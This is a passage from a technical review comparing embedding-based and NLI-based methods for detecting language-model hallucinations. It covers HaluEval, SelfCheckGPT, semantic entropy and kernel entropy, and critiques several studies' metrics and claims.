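The 0.958 is an AUROC, not a share of correct decisions, although the first version of the paper called the method "production-ready" at "96% accuracy". The recipes also produce exactly the foreign content that the method is meant to detect. Marín notes that other kinds of invention, such as plausible statistics or a mixture of true and false claims, might look different. The Groundlens documentation now gives expected values of about 0.8 for the general direction and 0.90 to 0.99 after calibration on at least 200 questions from the user's own field. It also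 attributes the 0.958 to such calibration, although the first version of the paper stressed that none had been necessary.

For the May version, Marín built a larger set with a looser procedure based on *provoked confabulation*, a term from clinical psychology for the false memories that people produce when pressed for an answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a question with one accepted answer.
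2. Write a correct answer from authoritative sources and verify it.
3. Have a non-expert answer from memory, without looking anything up.
4. Match the lengths of the two answers to within 20 percent, so that length cannot give the false one away.

This produced 212 pairs in nine domains. Of these, 65 were about programming, 40 about finance and 40 about medicine. The correct answers averaged 55.6 words and the invented ones 57.3.

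Marín found three patterns in the invented answers. In regulatory subjects, they used the official vocabulary but got the rules wrong. An answer about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, included a nonexistent flat 15 percent tax on withdrawals. In technical subjects, they had the structure of a correct description but the wrong content. For example, one described SQL's GROUP BY command, which combines rows that share a value, as a way to divide a query among several machines. In subjects such as biology, they often used a mechanism and vocabulary from a neighbouring field, as in the CRISPR example.

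Plain cosine identified the false answer in 69 to 78 percent of the pairs and NLI in 57.5 percent, where guessing would get 50 percent. With 212 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for NLI runs from about 51 to 64 percent, so it was barely better than guessing. Cosine was most accurate on the declarative subjects, at 87.8 percent, and least accurate on the technical ones, at 56.9 percent. If the technical pairs are the 65 on programming, guessing could also produce a score of 56.9 percent.

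The difference between subjects fits Marín's explanation. Borrowed vocabulary shifts an answer's embedding, but a false description that uses the right terms barely changes it. The 87.8 percent figure is therefore mainly evidence that encoders are sensitive to unusual vocabulary, which helps detect errors only when the errors contain it.

The experiment is weaker as a test of the proposed method. The paper gives no result for the Directional Grounding Index on these 212 pairs, although the index is its main tool for such errors. The comparison is also easier than real use, because the program was given a true and a false answer to the same question and only had to choose between them. A deployed detector receives one answer and must apply a threshold that works for every question.

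One English-speaking person wrote all the invented answers, so the results may partly reflect that person's habits. As Marín notes, this limits the validation and not the procedure, which other people could repeat in other languages. Until someone does, the percentages cover only one person's invented answers. Four of the nine domains also have fewer than 15 pairs.

### When NLI gets no reference

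TruthfulQA is the main test of the third type. Its false answers repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons, so they are about the same subject as the true answers. The table compares the May results on TruthfulQA with those on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Marín's index | Plain cosine | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (AUROC) | 0.805 (Semantic) | 0.941 | 0.748 |
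| 212 human-invented answers (share of pairs) | not reported | 69–78% | 57.5% |
| TruthfulQA (AUROC) | 0.535 (Directional) | 0.365 | 0.311 |

The Directional Grounding Index performs close to chance on TruthfulQA, as Marín predicted. The NLI and cosine scores are clearly below 0.5, but they still carry information about which answers are true. Reversing the NLI ranking would raise its AUROC from 0.311 to 0.689, and reversing cosine would give 0.635. Marín attributes this difference between true and false answers to the style in which annotators wrote them. Style would also explain the 0.76 in the first version, where the direction came from TruthfulQA's own correct answers. It could help a detector on this benchmark without helping it recognise misconceptions elsewhere.

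The NLI result has a simpler cause. In the tests without a reference, the classifier received only the question and the answer. "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't state which city is the capital, so it neither entails "The capital is Canberra" nor contradicts "The capital is Sydney". The correct label for both answers is neutral, and any difference between their scores must come from wording or from facts the classifier learned in training. Given the premise "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a working classifier should label the first answer as entailment and the second as contradiction.

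Marín chose this baseline because the paper is about systems that can see only a question and an answer. The comparison is legitimate in that setting, and it is a good reason not to run NLI on questions, but it doesn't test entailment against a reference. The 212 pairs would allow a fairer test, since each contains a verified answer that could serve as the premise. That test would also need a second correct answer to each question, worded differently, to check that the classifier accepts it.

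According to the Groundlens documentation, which cites the 0.311 as evidence, the third type of error limits "every embedding-based method, including NLI". The experiment does not support so broad a claim. Its NLI model was a cross-encoder, so the argument about separately computed embeddings does not apply to it. In December, Marín had recommended adding NLI to the Semantic Grounding Index because it can detect logical contradictions.

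The Directional Grounding Index had mixed results on two further datasets. It did better than NLI on the errors that specialists had marked in ExpertQA, again with no reference for the classifier. In WikiBio, a set of generated biographies, annotators used one label, "inaccurate", for both foreign content and wrong details in otherwise normal sentences. Marín reports that a direction learned from a dataset that mixes the two does not transfer to other datasets. The mixed case is probably more typical in practice, since users can't expect real errors to be sorted by type.

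### Would a reference rescue the third type?

The first version of the taxonomy paper proposed a way to detect the third type using a retrieved document. The claim that the FDIC insures deposits up to $500,000 looks like a correct answer on its own. If a retrieved document gives the correct limit of $250,000, the claim is unfaithful to that document, and Marín argued that the Semantic Grounding Index could then detect it.

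The first half of the argument is right, but the second conflicts with the formula. A sentence that repeats the document with one wrong figure makes a small angle with it, and because that angle is the denominator, the index is high. This is why "It opened in 2005" scored 2.31 in the clinic example. The May version avoids the problem by limiting Type I to answers that stay near the question, so the index does not cover a copied sentence with a wrong number. An entailment classifier can use the same document much more directly, by comparing $500,000 with $250,000.

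Marín lists other limitations of the index. It depends on a relevant reference, so a poor search result makes the angle meaningless. Its threshold may need adjusting for each field, and HaluEval's deliberately false answers may differ from the errors a system makes in ordinary use. The index measures whether an answer engages with a document, not whether the answer is correct.

### Sorting answers for review

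Marín now claims less than "production-ready" for the method. Groundlens calls it "triage" and states that it does not classify answers as right or wrong. It recommends sorting a batch by score and having people read the lowest-scoring answers, such as the bottom 5 percent. The same input always gets the same score, which helps a bank or hospital that must explain a past decision to an auditor. An encoder also costs almost nothing to run. The documentation puts an LLM judge at 5 to 20 cents per call, which is high by current prices. Do Rosario and Atef paid less than one cent per claim for GPT-6 Astra.

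Reviewers who read only the lowest-scoring answers will tend to catch foreign content but miss wrong dates and amounts in otherwise accurate sentences, which tend to score high. By default, the software puts any answer with a Semantic Grounding Index above 1.20 in its "high-trust" band, which would include the answer about the clinic that opened in 2005. For medical, legal and financial uses, the documentation therefore advises separately fact-checking each claim in the answers that pass.

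## Tests that run both methods on the same answers

Most direct comparisons of cosine similarity and NLI use HaluEval, and their results seem to contradict each other. Plain cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.941 in Marín's test, but other studies report 0.736, 0.38 or a false positive rate of 100 percent. The way ChatGPT produced the benchmark's false answers partly explains these differences.

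### False answers written to order

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, started with existing examples of question answering, dialogue and news summaries, 10,000 of each. Every example already had a correct response, and ChatGPT wrote a false counterpart. For questions, the prompt supplied a passage of background knowledge, the question and the right answer, and asked for an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". It described four ways to go wrong:

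- contradict the passage
- misunderstand the question
- answer too generally or too specifically
- state something that the passage doesn't imply

In the prompt's own example, the right answer "U.S. Highway 60" becomes "U.S. Highway 70".

ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each response, one from a single long prompt and one after a conversation that taught it the instructions piece by piece. It then chose between them, using a prompt with examples in which a right answer was chosen over a wrong one. Li and colleagues therefore expected ChatGPT to pick the version closer to the truth.

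HaluEval also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies to user requests. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 977 of them (19.5 percent). The comparisons of cosine similarity and NLI described here use the other part of HaluEval, where every error is one that ChatGPT was told to make.

### Length gives the labels away

The prompt allowed a false answer to have "about 5 more words" than the right one. When the right answer is a single word, such as "Conservative" in one of the published examples, a false answer six times as long would still follow the instruction.

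In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) tested answer length as a clue to hallucination on 10,000 HaluEval answers from the larger benchmark HaluBench. The faithful answers were mostly short names and the hallucinated ones long sentences. Word count alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.970. To remove this clue, the team kept equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated answers at every length, which left only 1,108 of the 10,000 answers.

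Some of the difference in length may be natural, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that false answers are also longer when models answer questions normally. Across three other question sets and two models shown a few sample answers, length alone had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73. This is far below the 0.970 on HaluEval, so length probably predicts false answers there mostly because of the way ChatGPT wrote them.

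*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports an even higher AUROC of 0.98 for a comparison of word frequencies on 500 HaluEval examples. But its formula measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer's, so a correct answer compared with itself would get a perfect score whatever its style. The word count is better evidence that style can reveal which answers are hallucinated, because it uses only the answer being judged.

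A classifier trained on HaluEval can learn such clues. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) trained a DeBERTa classifier on 21,000 HaluEval examples, then removed the reference from the test inputs.

| Task | F1 with the reference | F1 without the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |

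Chundru and Biswas say the overall drop confirms that the classifier reasons about entailment. That is plausible for summaries, but on questions the classifier did almost as well with nothing to check the answer against. They suggest it was responding to implausible names and numbers, but it could equally have been responding to long answers. On SciFact, a set of biomedical claims paired with evidence, the same classifier had an AUROC of 0.515, about the same as guessing.

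### Cosine, NLI and the two combined

For each HaluEval task, Faujdar and Kadvani used 1,000 examples to set thresholds and 2,000 to test. They did not train their detectors on HaluEval. Their cosine score compares the embeddings of the answer and the source. Their NLI score is 1 − P(entailment), with the first 800 characters of the source and some context as the premise.

They also tested two other measures of overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, and BERTScore matches the embeddings of individual tokens. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

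| Method | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 |
| Cosine | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 |
| NLI | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| Cosine and NLI combined | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 |

NLI beats cosine on all three tasks, and combining them beats either alone. On summaries, every method scores close to chance, though checking the source in chunks later raised NLI's score to 0.683.

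For the cosine figures, Faujdar and Kadvani treated *higher* similarity to the source as a sign of hallucination, a direction they fixed before the test. Software that checks answers by cosine normally flags low similarity instead. Flagging low similarity on the same answers would turn 0.736 into 0.264 and 0.656 into 0.344, both much worse than chance.

Their explanation is that ChatGPT wrote its false answers to stay on topic. Length probably matters too, because a full sentence has more in common with a passage than a bare name does. The ROUGE-L score, for example, is twice the length of the shared series of words, divided by the total length of the two texts. A correct two-word answer found in a 60-word passage scores 4/62, or 0.06. A false 12-word answer that shares seven words with the passage scores 14/72, or 0.19. On questions, this count of shared words did better than both cosine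 and NLI.

NLI has trouble with the same short answers. Most of its false alarms on questions were bare replies such as "two" or "Queen Margrethe II", which don't state enough for a premise to entail them. It also failed to flag fluent but made-up claims such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama".

This would explain why combining the methods helps. On questions, the combined score is 0.4 times the NLI score plus 0.6 times the cosine. Suppose NLI gives the correct answer "two" a risk of 0.9 and a false sentence a risk of 0.7, ranking them in the wrong order. If their cosines with the passage are 0.1 and 0.7, the combined scores are 0.42 and 0.70, so the false sentence now has the higher risk. Cosine might not make this correction on a benchmark whose correct answers were full sentences. On dialogue, the gain was smaller and the best mixture gave cosine a weight of only 0.1.

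### A threshold that guarantees recall

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, starts from a practical requirement. If a detector must catch about 95 percent of hallucinations, how many faithful answers will it flag as well? To set the threshold, Sinha uses *conformal prediction*, a way to turn any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate:

1. Collect n hallucinated answers and score each one, with higher scores for higher risk.
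2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the share of hallucinations that the detector may miss.
4. Multiply n + 1 by α, round up, and use the score in that position as the threshold.
5. Flag every new answer that scores at least as high.

With 19 hallucinated answers and α = 0.10, the threshold is the second-lowest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.10 = 2. The score of a new hallucination of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places below, between and above those 19 scores. Two of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of missing the hallucination is 2/20, or 10 percent.

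These steps don't use faithful answers, so the procedure guarantees recall but doesn't limit false positives. Whether the score is useful depends on how many false positives it produces.

Sinha's main score is the average of three risk measures. The first is one minus the answer's highest cosine similarity with any retrieved document. The second is one minus the entailment probability of the answer's least supported sentence. The third is the share of the answer's words that have no similar word in the documents. Low similarity or support raises all three measures, whereas Faujdar and Kadvani treat high cosine similarity as a warning.

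| Test set | Where the errors come from | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, writing false answers on request | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | ordinary output of several models | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

On HaluEval, cosine similarity alone also flagged every faithful answer, and so did a single NLI classifier. A larger encoder from OpenAI did no better. Two NLI classifiers combined wrongly flagged 57 percent of faithful answers, at 93 percent recall. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, wrongly flagged 7 percent, at 67 percent recall.

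Sinha concludes that real hallucinations stay so close to their sources that embeddings can't detect them, but that a model that reasons about the facts can. The term "semantic illusion" refers to this closeness.

### Weak points in Sinha's argument

The comparison between the judge and the NLI classifiers is unfair because the judge missed a third of the hallucinations, while the classifiers missed only 7 percent. A detector that is allowed to miss more can always raise fewer false alarms. Sinha estimates that the main score would have a false positive rate of about 78 percent at the judge's recall of 67 percent, so the judge is clearly better than the main score. There is no such estimate for the NLI classifiers, whose false positive rate at that recall could be anywhere from 0 to 57 percent. The judge's own false positive rate is also a little uncertain, since an appendix puts it at 11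 percent.

HaluEval's errors are artificial, like the swapped answers, although the paper calls them real and only the swapped answers synthetic. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's errors under instructions to make them plausible. RAGTruth contains errors that models made without being asked to, and the false positive rate of 88 percent there is good evidence that Sinha's score works badly outside HaluEval too.

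Sinha argues that embeddings become less useful as training makes models more fluent. The argument relies largely on comparing GPT-3's biographies, where half the faithful texts passed, with ChatGPT's answers in HaluEval, where none did. But ChatGPT had instructions to write convincing falsehoods and GPT-3 did not, so the difference may reflect the instructions more than the models.

The WikiBio figure is also unreliable. About 92 percent of the 238 WikiBio texts contain hallucinations, which leaves only about 19 faithful texts for estimating a false positive rate. Sinha reports 91.6 percent accuracy on this set and rightly calls it misleading, since flagging every text would give about 92 percent.

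In the published averages, hallucinations score higher than faithful texts on both WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302), by a wider margin on WikiBio. The paper also describes the score as changing direction on WikiBio, "opposite to HaluEval", but these averages don't show a reversal.

### Why the HaluEval results conflict

The studies differ in which texts they compared, whether high or low similarity counts as a warning, and whether they report results at one threshold or all of them.

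Faujdar and Kadvani compared the answer with its source, while Marín apparently took the cosine between the answer and the question. A false answer written as a full sentence may repeat much of the question, while a correct one-word answer repeats none of it, so here too the cosine may partly measure style. The two AUROCs, 0.736 and 0.941, measure different things and need not agree.

Chundru and Biswas report the lowest AUROC, about 0.38, from comparing the reference with the response on all three tasks together. They call this nearly random and don't say whether they treated low or high similarity as a warning. If they treated low similarity as a warning, as is usual, the opposite reading gives 0.62. Faujdar and Kadvani's three cosine results, from an encoder in the same MiniLM family, average 0.64. On that assumption, the two studies' results are similar except in direction. Their NLI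 results are also similar. Chundru and Biswas report 0.650 for a classifier without special training, and Faujdar and Kadvani's three figures average 0.69.

Sinha's false positive rate of 100 percent describes a single threshold, and the same detector could do much better at another. For example, a detector could score 945 of 1,000 hallucinated answers at 0.9, the other 55 at 0.1, and every faithful answer at 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, it would have Sinha's recall of 94.5 percent and flag every faithful answer. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would remove every false positive without lowering recall. The detector's AUROC would be 0.945, because a random hallucinated answer would outscore a random faithful one 94.5 percent of the time. No detector with Sinha's two rates can have a higher AUROC, because the 5.5 percent of hallucinations it misses must score below every faithful answer.

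A threshold set for 95 percent recall depends on the few hallucinations with the lowest scores. On HaluEval the threshold was 0.060, far below the average scores of both hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers, so it flagged nearly every answer.

Sinha's own score can't be as good as the imaginary one, because the paper reports further thresholds for HaluEval.

| Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|
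| 94.3% | 100% |
| 90.6% | 99.5% |
| 80.6% | 90.2% |
| 67% | about 78% (estimated) |

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, and this curve never falls as the false positive rate rises. Recall therefore can't exceed 80.6 percent at any false positive rate below 90.2 percent. Applying the same reasoning to each measured point caps the AUROC at about 0.82, and including the estimate in the last row lowers the cap to 0.71.

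In every row, the detector flags a larger share of the faithful answers than of the hallucinated ones. Reversing the rule in the third row would be mildly useful, since flagging answers below that threshold would catch 19.4 percent of the hallucinations and only 9.8 percent of the faithful answers. Unusually close agreement with the source is a warning sign in HaluEval, as Faujdar and Kadvani assumed. The averages differ slightly in the opposite direction, which is possible if a minority of hallucinations score very high and raise the average for hallucinations.

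A user could not rely on the reversed reading elsewhere. On the swapped answers from Natural Questions, it would get every case wrong.

### Answers that models wrote unprompted

Cosine similarity also scored below chance in an April 2026 test on a model's ordinary answers. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA-2-7B answer 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD v2 dataset. A second language model, Mistral-7B, labelled each answer as grounded or hallucinated. Cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.411, a count of shared words had 0.422, and a probe trained on LLaMA-2-7B's hidden states had 0.858.

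The paper doesn't specify which texts the cosine compared or whether high or low similarity counted as a warning. The method's name, "Cosine Similarity (Max)", matches a step elsewhere in the paper that takes an answer's highest similarity to any of the known correct answers. If the baseline did the same, the dataset may explain the result. Some SQuAD v2 questions have no answer in the passage, and the right response is to decline. With no correct answer to compare against, a proper refusal could get a similarity of zero and be ranked as the worst hallucination in the set. Salehmohamed and colleagues did not test NLI, so their result doesn't show which of the two methods is better.

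When every question has a known correct answer, the usual reading works better. *The Illusion of Progress* scored two models' answers to three question sets and used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts as labels. Without sample answers in the prompt, BERTScore had AUROCs of 0.769 and 0.730 for the two models. SummaC, which uses NLI, had 0.782 and 0.778. ROUGE-L scored higher than both, with 0.878 and 0.825.

Short references cause a different problem for NLI from the one in HaluEval. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model might reply that Jane Austen wrote it and that it appeared in 1813. A reference that says only "1813" doesn't entail the part about Austen, so a strict classifier will flag the correct answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared automatic labels with human ones in this setting. Faithfulness checks often penalised true additions,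 and ROUGE-L, BERTScore and strict NLI each made a different mix of errors. Telling LLM judges to distinguish missing information from contradiction greatly reduced false alarms for most of those tested.

Embeddings had one of their better results in SHROOM, a public competition in 2024. Its items were short outputs from systems that translate text, paraphrase it or define words. Up to five people judged each output, and the majority decided the label. One translation system turned a French sentence meaning "I polished up the floor and furniture" into "I've got the floor and the furniture", and all three people who judged that output called it a hallucination.

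*IRIT-Berger-Levrault at SemEval-2024* (Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2024) compared each output with a reference sentence and flagged it if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was too low. For translations and definitions, the reference was the output that the system should have produced. For paraphrases, it was the original sentence. The best of six encoders was right about 78 percent of the time in both parts of the competition. The organisers' baseline, a prompted language model, scored 74.5 and 69.6 percent, and the winners scored 81.2 and 84.7. The embedding system came 22nd in both parts, out of 45 entries in one and 48 in the other.

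The material suited the method because a correct output should mean the same as its reference and is about as long, so anything missing or added tends to lower the cosine. A one-word answer differs from a long passage in both meaning and length, even when the answer is right.

NLI did just as well on this task. Fallah, Gooran and colleagues (2024) ran both methods in *SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06*, though possibly not on exactly the same items as Bendahman's team. The table also gives the correlation between each method's score and the share of annotators who saw a hallucination. Each cell has one figure for each part of the competition.

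| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, LaBSE encoder (Fallah and colleagues) | 70.6%, 65.8% | 0.43, 0.46 |
| Cosine, Sentence-T5 encoder (Bendahman and colleagues) | 78.1%, 78.2% | 0.60, 0.64 |
| NLI, DeBERTa classifier (Fallah and colleagues) | 77.7%, 78.0% | 0.66, 0.69 |

The threshold accounts for some of the difference between the two encoders. Fallah and colleagues flagged outputs with a cosine of 0.5 or less, while Bendahman and colleagues tried values from 0.60 to 0.95 on labelled examples and chose about 0.85 for Sentence-T5. The encoder also mattered, because LaBSE's correlation with the annotators, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was much lower too. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the NLI classifier matched the accuracy of the best encoder.

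## Comparing an answer with other samples when there is no reference

When a language model answers from memory, a checker may have no trusted text to compare the answer with. The checker can instead ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, called samples. Models pick each word fragment partly at random, so the samples can differ, and they tend to differ more when the model has not learned the fact. Entailment classifiers and sentence encoders can both measure how much the samples agree. This agreement is used to estimate whether an answer is correct, not whether it is faithful to a document.

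### Contradictions between samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compare each sentence of an answer with N further answers to the same prompt. In the NLI version, each sample Sⁿ is the premise and the sentence r is the hypothesis. The score is the average contradiction probability over the samples:

P(contradict | r, Sⁿ) = exp(z_C) / (exp(z_E) + exp(z_C))

S(r) = (1/N) Σ_n P(contradict | r, Sⁿ)

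Suppose a model answers that a clinic opened in 2015. Six of ten further samples give 2015, three give 2005 and one gives 2010. If the classifier returns 0.02 for matching years and 0.98 for different ones, the score is (6 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.98)/10 = 0.40. If the original answer had been 2010, nine samples would have contradicted it and the score would have been 0.88.

The formula leaves out the neutral logit, which makes it unreliable for details that the samples don't mention. With probabilities of 0.03 for entailment, 0.92 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction, "Treatment is free" gets a score of 0.05/0.08 = 0.63. Swapping the entailment and contradiction values would give 0.38.

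Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 biographies, which Sinha later used, and drew 20 samples for each. Annotators found 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences in the biographies at least partly inaccurate. The table shows how well three versions of the score correlate with human ratings of whole passages. The last column shows the correlation when the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article is used instead of the samples.

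| Comparison method | Against 20 samples | Against Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (token embeddings) | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| NLI | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Prompted language model | 0.78 | 0.86 |

NLI performed much better than the embedding method in both columns. A real reference improved NLI and the prompted model but made almost no difference to BERTScore.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced another measure of agreement in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The best-known account is by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their target is *confabulation*, by which they mean wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. The method has three steps:

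1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

Entailment in both directions is necessary because a longer answer can entail a shorter one without meaning the same thing. The classifier also receives the question, since "Paris" alone entails nothing about France. In the simplest version, the probability p_c of a group is its share of the samples:

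SE = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

The ten clinic samples form groups of 6, 3 and 1, so the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different answers would give ln 10 = 2.30. The entropy describes the question, unlike SelfCheckGPT's score, which describes a particular answer. It stays at 0.90 whether the model's final reply is 2015 or 2010, and regardless of which year is correct.

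Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, using models from 2023. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.691, because it counts paraphrases as disagreement. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698.

The grouping can be too strict and separate compatible answers. A model asked when BSkyB's digital service began sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in different groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. Long answers need extra steps because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split long answers into single claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new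 answers to those questions.

### Kernel language entropy

*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the groups with degrees of similarity. Its method, KLE, runs NLI in both directions on every pair of answers. Each direction adds 1 to the pair's weight for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction.

The weights form a matrix W. Subtracting W from the diagonal matrix D of its row sums gives the graph Laplacian L = D − W, from which KLE computes a *heat kernel*:

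K = exp(−tL)

The kernel describes how heat would spread between the answers if the weights were connections, and t sets how long it spreads. KLE then rescales K so that each diagonal entry is 1/N, where N is the number of answers, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues λ_i:

KLE = −Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i

For two answers with weight w, the eigenvalues are (1 + tanh(tw))/2 and (1 − tanh(tw))/2. The table uses t = 0.3, a default setting.

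| Relation between two answers | Weight | Semantic entropy | KLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Entailment one way, neutral the other | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Neutral both ways | 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Contradiction both ways | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

KLE therefore treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as closer than two conflicting years. Ten matching answers score 0.15 out of a possible 2.30, rather than zero, because the heat spreads only part of the way.

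Nikitin and colleagues proved that a suitable kernel reproduces semantic entropy exactly. Their heat-kernel version outperformed semantic entropy and the other baselines in most of the 60 combinations of models and question sets. They suggested investigating kernels based on embeddings.

### EGKE

Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, tried this in October 2026. They joined the question to each answer, encoded the result, and calculated the weight for each pair from the distance between the embeddings e_i and e_j:

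w_ij = exp(−‖e_i − e_j‖² / (2σ²))

The rest of KLE stayed the same. Comparing ten answers takes ten embeddings instead of the 90 NLI calls KLE needs for the 45 pairs. Only the comparison takes less computation, since the model must still write all ten answers. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues found that gathering the evidence often uses most of the resources a detector needs.

EGKE had a higher AUROC than KLE in 24 of the 30 combinations of six models and five question sets. The table averages the published figures across the six models.

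| Question set | Semantic entropy | KLE | EGKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| All | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The 24 wins are weaker evidence against NLI than they seem. Semantic entropy also uses NLI, and EGKE beat it in 15 of the 30 cases. Sankalpana and colleagues also chose the bandwidth σ = 0.1 by its average score on the same question sets, but left t at its default. At σ = 0.2, EGKE's average falls to about 0.77, about the same as KLE's, and at 0.3 it is lower. All six models date from 2023.

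An April 2026 study suggests the opposite. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) multiplied NLI and cosine similarities together and varied the weight of each. With a small Llama model, the average AUROC was 80.4 percent when NLI dominated, 79.4 when cosine dominated and 80.9 with equal weights. KLE beat semantic entropy on average for three of their four models, the reverse of the result in the EGKE tests. Li and Du also found that ten samples were enough, since fifty did no better. AUROC was 72.9 percent with three samples and 77.5 with five.

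### Results on newer models

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) applied semantic entropy to GPT-5.4 in September and found that it did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62 on seven question sets. Depending on the set, 39 to 99 percent of hallucinated cases had all their samples in one group, which makes the entropy zero.

Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by cosine similarity instead of NLI, with thresholds between 0.80 and 0.95. "It opened in 2005" and "It opened in 2015" could easily pass such a threshold and count as the same answer. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore come from the grouping.

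Their other results support this. They calculated von Neumann entropy, the eigenvalue entropy that KLE uses, directly from the cosines without forming groups. This raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 from 0.49 to 0.75 on summaries of financial texts and from 0.50 to 0.77 on reading handwritten cheques, so the samples must have differed in ways that the threshold hid. The gain depends on the model, since the same score reached only 0.47 and 0.58 on these tasks with GPT-4.1-mini. A measure based on GPT-5.4's token probabilities averaged 0.69, against 0.65 for the ungrouped cosines.

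None of these three 2026 comparisons ran NLI on samples from a model as recent as GPT-5.4, so it is still unknown which method works better on current models.

### Why embeddings might suit this task

Embeddings can match NLI when comparing samples, which is surprising because they are poor at checking an answer against a reference. One possible reason is that the samples are short answers to the same question, with similar length and form, so differences in wording are less likely to mask differences in meaning. None of these studies tested this by varying only the length of the answers. NLI was far ahead of BERTScore on SelfCheckGPT's long biographies, which fits this explanation, but BERTScore compares tokens and is not a sentence encoder. Arithmetic fits less well, because answers may differ only in a number, and all six cases in which EGKE failed to beat KLE were on SVAMP, an arithmetic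 dataset.

Graded similarity is another possible explanation. Two results support it: Pawar and colleagues improved their results by dropping the groups, and Li and Du lost 1.5 points when they replaced soft groups with hard ones. EGKE's best bandwidth, σ = 0.1, is harder to reconcile with it. For unit vectors, this bandwidth gives a pair with a cosine of 0.99 a weight of 0.37, but a pair at 0.95 only 0.007. At σ = 0.3 the weights would fall more gradually, from 0.89 to 0.57, yet the results were worse. A plausible reading of these findings is that the useful differences lie between answers with very similar embeddings, which an ordinary threshold would treat as the same.

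Grading also can't explain an advantage over KLE, which already grades its NLI labels, but KLE's treatment of neutral pairs might. One model gave a different function each time it was asked what the protein STARD10 does. A protein can have several functions, so such answers need not contradict each other. If ten answers were all neutral to each other, semantic entropy would reach its maximum of 2.30, but KLE would be 1.30. That is less than the 1.45 it gives the clinic's groups of 6, 3 and 1, assuming that the different years contradict each other. EGKE would give all ten answers low weights if their embeddings were far enough apart. Sankalpana and colleagues did not test this explanation, and KLE did beat semantic entropy on BioASQ with the two largest models in its original tests.

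The task is also easier for embeddings. Measuring how much answers vary doesn't require knowing which answer is true or which text entails the other, so it doesn't matter that cosine similarity is symmetric. This follows from the definition of the task, but its effect on accuracy is untested. The closest evidence is from SelfCheckGPT, which compared checking answers against other samples with checking them against Wikipedia. BERTScore did almost as well with samples as with Wikipedia, but NLI did better than BERTScore in both conditions.

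### Errors that repeat

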